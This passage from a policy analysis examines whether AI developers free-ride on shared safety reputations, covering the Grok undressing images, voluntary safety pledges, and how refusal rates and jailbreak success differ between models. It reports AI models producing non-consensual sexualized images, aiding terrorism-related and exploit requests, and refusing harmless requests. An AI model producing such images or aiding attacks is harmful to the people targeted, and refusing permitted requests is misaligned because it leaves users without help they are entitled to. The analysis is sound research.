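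After the program began, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry. But when another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members, so non-members were free-riding on the program. Barnett and King note that earlier studies had not found that members cut pollution faster than other companies. They suggest that the program worked through plant tours, local outreach and prompt information after accidents, although they did not measure this communication. If they are right, a shared safety program can reduce an industry's shared blame without making its plants safer.

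Other changes around 1990 could have contributed to the decline. Barnett and King looked for evidence that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found none. An accident may also bring a rival new customers while raising the prospect of stricter regulation, so a small net loss in the rival's share price could be the sum of two large, opposite effects. In older research that Barnett and King review, General Motors lost more than the company at fault when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars.

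The same study is harder to do for AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices are a poor measure of trust in their models. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), no company focused solely on AI had gone public until Anthropic did on November 19, 2026.

### The Grok images

At the end of 2025, users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week beginning December 25. According to Computer Weekly, the group found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

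British regulators focused on the company responsible. Ofcom (2026), the country's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation into it a week later. The data protection regulator approached both X and xAI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a worldwide backlash, and its headline names Musk, X and Grok but no other developer. It would have been hard to blame anyone else, because Grok had posted the images publicly from an account in its own name, on a network owned by the company that built it.

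On January 13, eight American senators wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Snap and Reddit, as well as X, about sexualized images made without the subject's consent (Office of Senator Schiff, *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media*, 2026). In the accompanying press release, Schiff's office calls protecting people from such images "a responsibility shared by platforms, policymakers, and the broader ecosystem." The senators grouped the companies as online platforms, where people share the images, and not as AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic received no letter. It is also not certain that the senators blamed the other five companies for X's conduct, because they believed that such images were circulating on other platforms too.

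Pressure on a single company had some effect. By January 15, ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, X had announced restrictions on editing images of real people. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. According to Taylor Wessing, the restrictions reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X, and people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of January 15.

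The investigations and headlines show who got the blame, but not whether Grok lost users, or whether its rivals gained customers or lost some of the public's trust. Its rivals could have both gained customers and lost trust, since a user might leave Grok for a competitor while becoming warier of all image generators.

### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026, a coalition singled out Anthropic largely because of the company's claims about itself, whereas Grok's critics had been reacting to the chatbot's behavior. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public.

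*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's charges against Anthropic. The Center says that Anthropic warns about AI that builds better AI while presenting this to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety framework in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who runs the Center, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers chose to join a campaign, so their number is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

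The organizers wrote that Anthropic and its rivals were all racing to build superintelligence, but that only Anthropic portrayed itself as a safety company. They did not suggest that other developers were safer. Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement four months after the institute's expert panel had given Anthropic its highest grade, a C+. Both judgments can be true, because the most careful company in an industry can still be unsafe. But someone who saw only the statement could easily conclude that Anthropic was the least careful developer.

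People who single out one company may still judge it inaccurately. Barnett and King describe protests against Starbucks and Nike over conditions at their suppliers, even though those conditions were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers and in some cases were better. Activists may choose a company because it is famous, or because its conduct contrasts more strikingly with its advertising.

Even if every charge against Anthropic is true, the company's use of its own safety brand is not free-riding, because the first condition for free-riding is a sign that several developers share. It would be closer to overstated advertising. The episode also shows a drawback of building an individual reputation for safety. Critics can hold a company to its claim that it is unusually careful, while a company that only signs the same pledge as everyone else is a less obvious target. Some developers may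 decide that they are better off relying only on shared pledges.

Anthropic's sale went ahead despite the statement and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. This is weak evidence about whether the criticism affected investors, because nobody knows how much the sale would have raised without it.

### Which audiences pool

Consumers probably judge AI developers as a group most when a story is about "AI" and least when it is about a company's decision. The experiments support the first claim fairly well. The evidence for the second comes mainly from the comparison between algorithms and brands, which did not involve AI companies.

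Business buyers should be better at telling developers apart, though perhaps not because of technical knowledge. The computing specialists in the study by Longoni and colleagues generalized from an algorithm's failure about as much as the general public did. Information about who had built each system removed the effect, and a hospital comparing two suppliers has that information. It might still treat them alike on safety if both can tick the same box on its checklist. None of these studies tested professional buyers of AI systems.

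Investors and insurers have a financial reason to examine each developer closely, but doing so is expensive. After the Bhopal disaster, an insurance broker complained that underwriters were treating every operation associated with chemicals as if it were the Bhopal plant, even when it posed no danger to the public. An insurer with little data on AI accidents might similarly group AI developers together, and a careful start-up would then pay a premium based on the industry's worst members.

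Governments investigate particular companies, as in Ofcom's case against X, but their laws usually cover a whole category. The U.S. government made all chemical producers pay toward cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which companies had contributed to them. Britain's response to Grok combined the two approaches. In February, while its investigation of X went on, Ofcom described the limits on how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. If Parliament removed those limits, the new rules would probably bind other chatbot companies as well, including those whose chatbots had never produced such an image.

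### Inherited blame and borrowed trust

When people judge AI developers as a group, they blame careful companies for failures those companies had no part in and give lax ones trust they haven't earned. The experiments and the chemical industry study measured only the blame. Manoli and colleagues compared a harmful act with a neutral one and left good acts to later research. Longoni and colleagues studied failures, and Barnett and King studied accidents.

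Trust may spread less easily than blame among AI developers. People who think all AIs are much alike ought to generalize from good conduct as well as bad, but failures make the news far more often than refusals do. If blame spreads widely and credit hardly spreads at all, judging developers as a group would hurt careful ones without helping lax ones much. Careful developers would still have a reason to resent their lax rivals, but for the damage they cause rather than for free-riding. To test for free-riding, an experiment could describe one developer's thorough safety testing to participants, then ask whether they would trust an unfamiliar rival's chatbot with their medical records.

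Individual reputation limits free-riding when a failure is public, easy to understand and easy to trace. The Grok images met all three conditions, but X acted only after they had spread. Even customers who judge each developer on its own record cannot punish one for skipped tests or a badly guarded model that they never hear about. An obscure developer has even less to fear, because reporters are less likely to examine its products.

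## What AI companies that sign shared safety pledges go on to do

A shared pledge encourages outsiders to judge its signers together, because the companies' names appear under the same promises and few readers check later which companies kept them. Leading AI developers have backed at least five such pledges since 2023. Researchers have studied the oldest one most closely, comparing what the companies promised with what they could show they had done.

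### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* covers testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the trained parameters), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, reporting on each major model, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

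Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. The two researchers agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

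The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The indicators themselves varied even more than the companies:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
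| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its testing covers every kind of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| It runs a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies earned the point for forum membership by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency set up. Membership of the consortium is itself a safety label, and Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members use the consortium to share information about risks.

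Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores described there fit only the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

Early signers averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the companies that joined in September 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. These are nearly the same finding, because the forum's members are six of the seven early signers. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37 percent, which hints that signing early made little difference by itself, though one company is weak evidence.

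The forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But companies choose whether to join, and these six may have been more careful, or more used to publishing, from the start. The study also has no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether signing changed how companies behaved. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers of future pledges report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

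### What a missing document proves

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company could have neglected the commitment or simply not published what it did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The main exception is the promise to report on new models, though the promise on testing also includes disclosing safety procedures. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, because a detailed description could help someone steal them.

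How much a zero reveals therefore depends on how likely a company is to publicize what it does. Suppose half of all signers have a program to detect insider threats, and only a fifth of those mention it publicly. Out of 100 signers, 50 have no program and 40 have one they don't mention. Finding no public evidence of a program then lowers the chance that a company has one only slightly, from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

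Unlike weight security, bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws, work only if people know about them. If, to use invented but plausible numbers, half of companies have a bounty and 95 percent of those advertise it, a company with no advertised bounty has about a 5 percent chance of having one. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports, which under these assumptions is stronger evidence of neglect than the eleven zeros on weight security.

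Some companies may also have promised less than their scores imply. In the July 2023 text, the promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than any released at the time, while in the September version they apply to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that never built such a model could score badly without breaking those promises, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some signers largely do not develop models.

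The scores can also be too generous. Eight companies make no models that produce images or sound, but they received full credit for marking such content. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it a point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score also doesn't rule out serious lapses later. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, the highest scorer, ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. Months later, there was a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

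A signer's silence about its safety practices also complicates the charge of free-riding, because outsiders believe a label partly on the basis of public evidence. A signer that guards its weights well but tells nobody is careful, but it leaves signers that do publish evidence to give outsiders a reason to trust the pledge. Blaming such a company would be harsh if disclosure really endangered its security. But at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose something without much risk.

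### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had also signed the White House text, while others, such as xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, had not. All 16 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

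Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so a promise to publish one is much easier to verify than a promise to guard model weights. But a company can publish a weak framework and still keep its promise. Each company sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them high enough may never have to hold back a model. The Future of Life Institute's grades for five published frameworks suggest that the frameworks differ considerably in quality.

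Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause but still has a safety framework, so a hospital that checks only whether a supplier has a framework would not have noticed the change.

### Copying a practice or copying its name

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top". When the developer publicly adopts a safety practice, customers, journalists and potential employees think better of it, and its rivals adopt the practice so as not to look worse. The first developer then loses its advantage and has to find another way to stand out, but the whole industry is safer. Amodei has cited interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as a field that other companies took up after Anthropic invested in it.

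The spread of safety frameworks partly fits this account. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, and many other companies published theirs after promising governments that they would. Government pressure could explain much of the spread even if no company was trying to match Anthropic's reputation.

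A race to the top and free-riding both begin when a rival wants the trust that a careful developer has earned. Which one follows depends on what outsiders can check. If customers can see how thoroughly each company tests its models, the rival has to improve its testing to catch up, but if they can see only that each company has a "safety framework", it can gain the same trust by writing a document. Companies then copy the careful developer's label faster than its testing, which makes free-riding easier.

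Evidence that a company gave something up would help to tell the two apart. A company that has really copied a demanding practice should be able to show that it delayed a release, withheld a model, or moved staff and computing power to testing. The study of the White House commitments allows a rough version of this comparison. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, while only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the listed risks. Companies that copy only easy or profitable practices would produce this pattern. Secrecy also explains some of the difference, although a company has less reason to hide which risks it tests for than how it protects its weights.

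If a rival adopts a practice after a careful developer does, and before any law or pledge calls for it, reputation becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers could also watch whether rivals keep a promise after Anthropic drops it. Rivals that were only keeping up appearances would have little reason to, while those that had come to believe in the promise might. Published frameworks would show the wording each company kept, but only internal records would show whether that wording had ever affected a decision.

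### The EU Code of Practice

Most of these pledges offer signers nothing more definite than goodwill, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives signers a legal advantage. They can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in some other way.

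Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta publicly refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Signing the EU code is also a poor guide to how careful a company is about safety. xAI accepted the code's safety chapter, yet the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the lowest grade a year later. The panel judged the company's general conduct, not its compliance with the code, so xAI may have kept its promises in Europe. Meta refused to sign, which may reflect objections to the code's legal demands and does not prove that it takes less care. But Meta gets no credit from the label, while a buyer who hears that xAI "signed the EU code" may give it credit for all three chapters when it accepted only the one on safety.

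### The White House accord of 2026

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed in September 2026 is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company committed itself to four steps:

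1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for alignment, meaning how well they behave as intended. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
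4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the one-page accord and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The accord set no penalties or timeline. President Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the accord's steps, so signing may have required little of the most careful companies.

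Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. The missing signatures are not good evidence that the two companies are lax. In the study of the 2023 commitments, both scored well above Nvidia, which met half of the indicators. If the accord helps to put off legislation, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without having promised to take the four steps, and so will free-ride on its political effect, though not on its label. But Trump already opposed federal legislation, so the accord may have changed little.

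In October, the government's new AI task force began work and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3, it agreed on the accord's first deadlines with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
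|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but they mostly cover the first steps. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor. Two companies could meet every deadline even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one.

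Reports also differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), describes the deadlines as binding but adds that the consequences of missing one, if any, are unknown. The White House described the measures as commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet, according to Faisal, and the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself "nonbinding". A deadline without a penalty can still put pressure on a company that misses it when five rivals meet it, but only if the companies or the task force announce who complied.

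Supporters see the accord as a foundation to build on. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open. According to the Associated Press, one critic, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet policy research center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

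### The Dumfries House Principles

On December 4, 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published ten principles for AI at a reception in Buckingham Palace. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential talks followed. The principles include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Some have more specific implications, such as that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health or education, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

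It is unclear which companies have accepted the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as contributors, not signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, nevertheless calls several of the companies signatories. A company may therefore get credit for signing a pledge that it only helped to write.

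The foundation states that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. No organization checks whether companies follow them, and they carry no penalties. Thesis9 suggests that they could still be useful because critics can quote them when a company's conduct falls short. That would work best for the specific parts, because a journalist can find out whether a company's medical product lets patients appeal to a human, while whether the company has shown "prudence" is open to dispute.

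### Which pledges meet the test for free-riding

The table covers three of the test's four conditions. It leaves out the third, that a developer gains from the care others take, because that condition is the least certain for all five pledges.

| Pledge | Do several developers share it? | Can outsiders tell careful signers from lax ones? | Do some signers contribute less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, 2023** | Yes, 16 companies | Partly, from a study of public documents | Yes in published evidence, probably in care |
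| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Yes, 16 companies at first | Experts can compare frameworks, but most buyers won't | Probably, judging by the grades for five frameworks |
| **EU Code of Practice, 2025** | Yes, though xAI signed only one chapter | Regulators can demand more information than buyers get | Unknown, because a signature alone shows little |
| **White House accord, 2026** | Yes, six companies | Hardly, until auditors report and someone publishes the results | Too early to know |
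| **Dumfries House Principles, 2026** | Probably, but without a list of signatories | No | Impossible to measure for the vaguer principles |

The 2023 commitments come closest to meeting the test. Before the study appeared, nobody had scored all 16 companies in detail, though MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signers about their progress after one year and received six replies. A business buyer in 2024 who took a signature as evidence of safety would have had trouble telling a company that met 24 of the indicators from one that met 11.

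None of this evidence shows that a lax signer won customers, or escaped regulation, because careful companies had signed the same text. An experiment could tell participants that an unfamiliar developer had signed a safety pledge, and tell only half of them that Anthropic and Google had signed it too. If that half trusted the developer more, the difference would measure how much trust it gained from being named alongside better-known companies, but not whether those companies deserved that trust.

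At the White House in September, Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one", Duball reports. That encourages people to treat the six signers alike. By February 2027, it should be possible to ask each signer who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine and whether the board committee has met.

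## Refusal norms and the developer that refuses less

A refusal norm has no text, signatories or deadlines, yet people probably rely on it more often than on any pledge. A school that gives its pupils a chatbot assumes the chatbot will refuse certain requests, even if nobody there has heard of the White House accord.

### How a refusal norm forms

At first, each developer decides for itself what its model should refuse. It writes a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model, and trains the model to decline requests that would break the policy. It may also add classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Companies' policies differ in many details but overlap on the worst harms, since almost nobody defends helping a stranger make a biological weapon. Once most well-known models decline such requests, people come to expect all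 models to decline them, and the press reports on one that doesn't.

Companies also copy one another. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, and it reports that some other companies have introduced similar ones (Anthropic, 2026). It credits its policy with encouraging this, although its rivals faced the same danger and might have acted anyway. Developers with weaker safeguards may also be starting to hold back dangerous abilities. In 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

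A usage policy takes almost no effort to write, so the norm needs other supports. Two of these are bad press, which helped push X to restrict Grok's image editing, and the fear of lawsuits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that a company that has guarded against a risk cannot easily call the harm unforeseeable if it later weakens its safeguards. A company that has refused a kind of request therefore takes on some legal risk if it starts to answer it.

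Law can also produce refusals that have little to do with safety. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The most likely explanation is pressure from the Chinese authorities. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how careful a model's developer is about safety.

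The norm is strongest for the most obvious dangers. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the counter-terrorism organization Tech Against Terrorism described a test in which 27 models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about topics such as how a group avoids detection (operational security). Tech Against Terrorism suggests that developers had prepared for the questions they expected. A parent who assumes that chatbots "don't help terrorists" is therefore relying on a norm that covers only part of what terrorists do.

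In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis chose a similarly narrow core for its new safety index. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which the firm's industry partners identified as their main concerns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment and there is hardly a shared norm for a developer to free-ride on.

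### Borrowed trust and diverted users

A developer that refuses less can free-ride on trust that other companies earned, as when a school assumes the developer's chatbot behaves like the famous ones. It can also undercut its rivals by attracting users who switch because it answers requests that other chatbots refused. Undercutting works best when the developer's laxity is well known.

The same company can benefit from other developers' refusal norms and also attract users who want fewer refusals, if the two audiences don't talk to each other. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 subscribers, of whom 90,000 assume that it refuses what others refuse and 10,000 came because it doesn't. A newspaper then reports its low refusal rate. If a third of the first group leave and 5,000 new users arrive wanting an unrestricted chatbot, the company loses a net 25,000 subscribers. A rival that had only sold itself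 as "uncensored" would gain from the same article.

Publishing refusal rates therefore hurts a free rider, but it may help an undercutter by advertising that it refuses less. It can also turn a free rider into an undercutter, because a developer that has lost its school and hospital customers has less reason to refuse anything. Without a binding minimum rule, the main limits on an undercutter are lawsuits and the risk that firms it depends on, such as banks and cloud providers, won't do business with it.

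### Why protection depends on the weakest provider

If one model refuses someone's request, that person will probably try several others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that people can access.

Suppose that five models each refuse a harmful request 99 percent of the time and a sixth refuses it 40 percent of the time. A person who tries each model once is stopped only if all six refuse. If the refusals are independent, meaning that one model's response tells us nothing about the next one's, the probability of this is

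0.99⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 0.38.

If the sixth model also refused 99 percent of the time, the chance that all six would refuse would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent. One lax developer thus lowers the chance of stopping a persistent person from 94 to 38 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers train their models on similar material, so the models may misjudge the same requests. The table shows how much these shared errors could matter.

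| Chance that all six models refuse | Refusals independent | Refusals overlap as much as possible | Refusals overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All six refuse 99 percent of the time** | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| **Five refuse 99 percent, one 40 percent** | 38% | 40% | 35% |

The lax model does about the same damage in every case, and the careful developers can do little to repair it. Assuming the models refuse independently, the chance of stopping the person would rise only from 38 to 40 percent if all five careful developers raised their refusal rates to 99.9 percent. If the lax developer instead raised its rate from 40 to 80 percent, the chance would double to 76 percent. Most of the benefit from further safety work would therefore come from the lax developer, which is the least inclined to do it.

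The calculation exaggerates the danger from people who are not persistent. Someone who picks one of the six models at random and gives up after a refusal is stopped 89 percent of the time. If the lax model has only 2 percent of users and the person chooses as other users do, the figure is 98 percent. Refusals by careful developers also slow a persistent person down and, as FAR.AI notes, give security staff more chances to notice. A lax model may also be less capable and so less useful.

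### How much refusal rates differ

Developers rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so comparisons between companies depend mostly on governments and other outside testers.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is one of the most detailed government tests. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 questions about cyberattacks, each of which had an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

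CAISI tested the American models through online services, with their developers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. The test therefore didn't include any filters that Z.ai adds to its service. It fairly represents what someone can get from a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but it may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's chatbot.

The gap was wider in an earlier test. In 2025, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common adversarial technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The difference between countries may be shrinking, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, but the tests were not identical.

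A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how safe its model is. Tech Against Terrorism asked the 27 models in its test plain, single questions and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Anthropic's Claude and Abu Dhabi's Falcon3 scored as the safest, and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was close behind. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but then answered it, so a casual observer could mistake some of these answers for refusals.

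The 57 percent figure is a little low for ordinary models, because the sample included two models deliberately altered to stop refusing. Without them, the figure would be about 61 percent, assuming every model received the same number of questions. The sample also counted a small open-weight model as much as one with hundreds of millions of users.

Well-known American developers also differ in how often their models refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google had scored 77 percent in the study of the 2023 White House commitments, only three points below Anthropic.

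The same Google model looks much safer on other tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven models from several developers. On standard benchmarks, it gave GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06 percent, and most models did well at refusing explicitly harmful requests. A buyer who saw only those averages would think the two models nearly equal and miss the gap that Kowal and colleagues found.

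More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests of AI models. It estimates the chance that a model's safeguards fail in a single attempt by someone trying to defeat them:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra** | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| **OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol** | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| **Google's Gemini 4 Neon** | 5.7% | 6.2% |

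Small differences in how often attacks succeed grow with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 13 percent chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards and a 44 percent chance of breaking Neon's. Gray Swan also ran a public competition in November in which thousands of participants attacked 24 models. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent of attempts, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent. Both companies had signed the White House accord two months earlier.

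These tests show that models differ greatly in how well they meet the same public expectation, but the tests do not measure how many customers would leave if they knew about the differences.

### When fewer refusals show better judgment

A model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests, but it would be useless to a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder. A developer that answers such people is meeting a need its rivals have neglected, so its extra customers are not evidence of free-riding.

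Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to test for excessive caution. It contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, alongside similar prompts that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers 450 prompts and 81 models, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Obvious cases of excessive caution are therefore now a weak basis for choosing between those models.

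Artificial Analysis tries to measure both kinds of error in current models. Its index, launched on December 1, 2026, uses five evaluations and covers 56 models. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals.

The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide which model looks safer. Suppose model A refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 90 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95 percent and answers 99 percent. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, B scores higher, 96.3 to 96.0. If it counts three times as much, A scores higher, 96.75 to 96.0.

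Which model is better depends on the harm and on how common malicious requests are. Suppose that 1,000 of a million chemistry questions are malicious. Model A would answer 10 of those and refuse 99,900 harmless questions, while Model B would answer 50 and refuse 9,990 harmless ones. Refusing fewer harmless questions would justify 40 extra answers about making stink bombs, but would fall far short of justifying 40 about nerve agents.

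This distinction affects how to read the government tests. Many cyber tasks have both harmful and legitimate uses, so CAISI wrote malicious purposes into its cyber questions. A model that answered those questions was not showing good judgment. The exploit-development tasks are more ambiguous, since defenders also build exploits to find out which flaws to fix first. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse any of these tasks is therefore weaker evidence of laxity than the same result on the malicious questions would have been. The biology test measured whether models answered and in how much detail but did not check accuracy, so some of the extra answers may have been useless.

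### "Others will supply it anyway"

A developer that wants to refuse less can argue that its refusals make no difference. The argument has four premises:

1. A comparable model already answers the request.
2. Anyone who meets a refusal here will find that model and use it.
3. One more source of help therefore adds no harm.
4. A refusal that prevents no harm achieves nothing.

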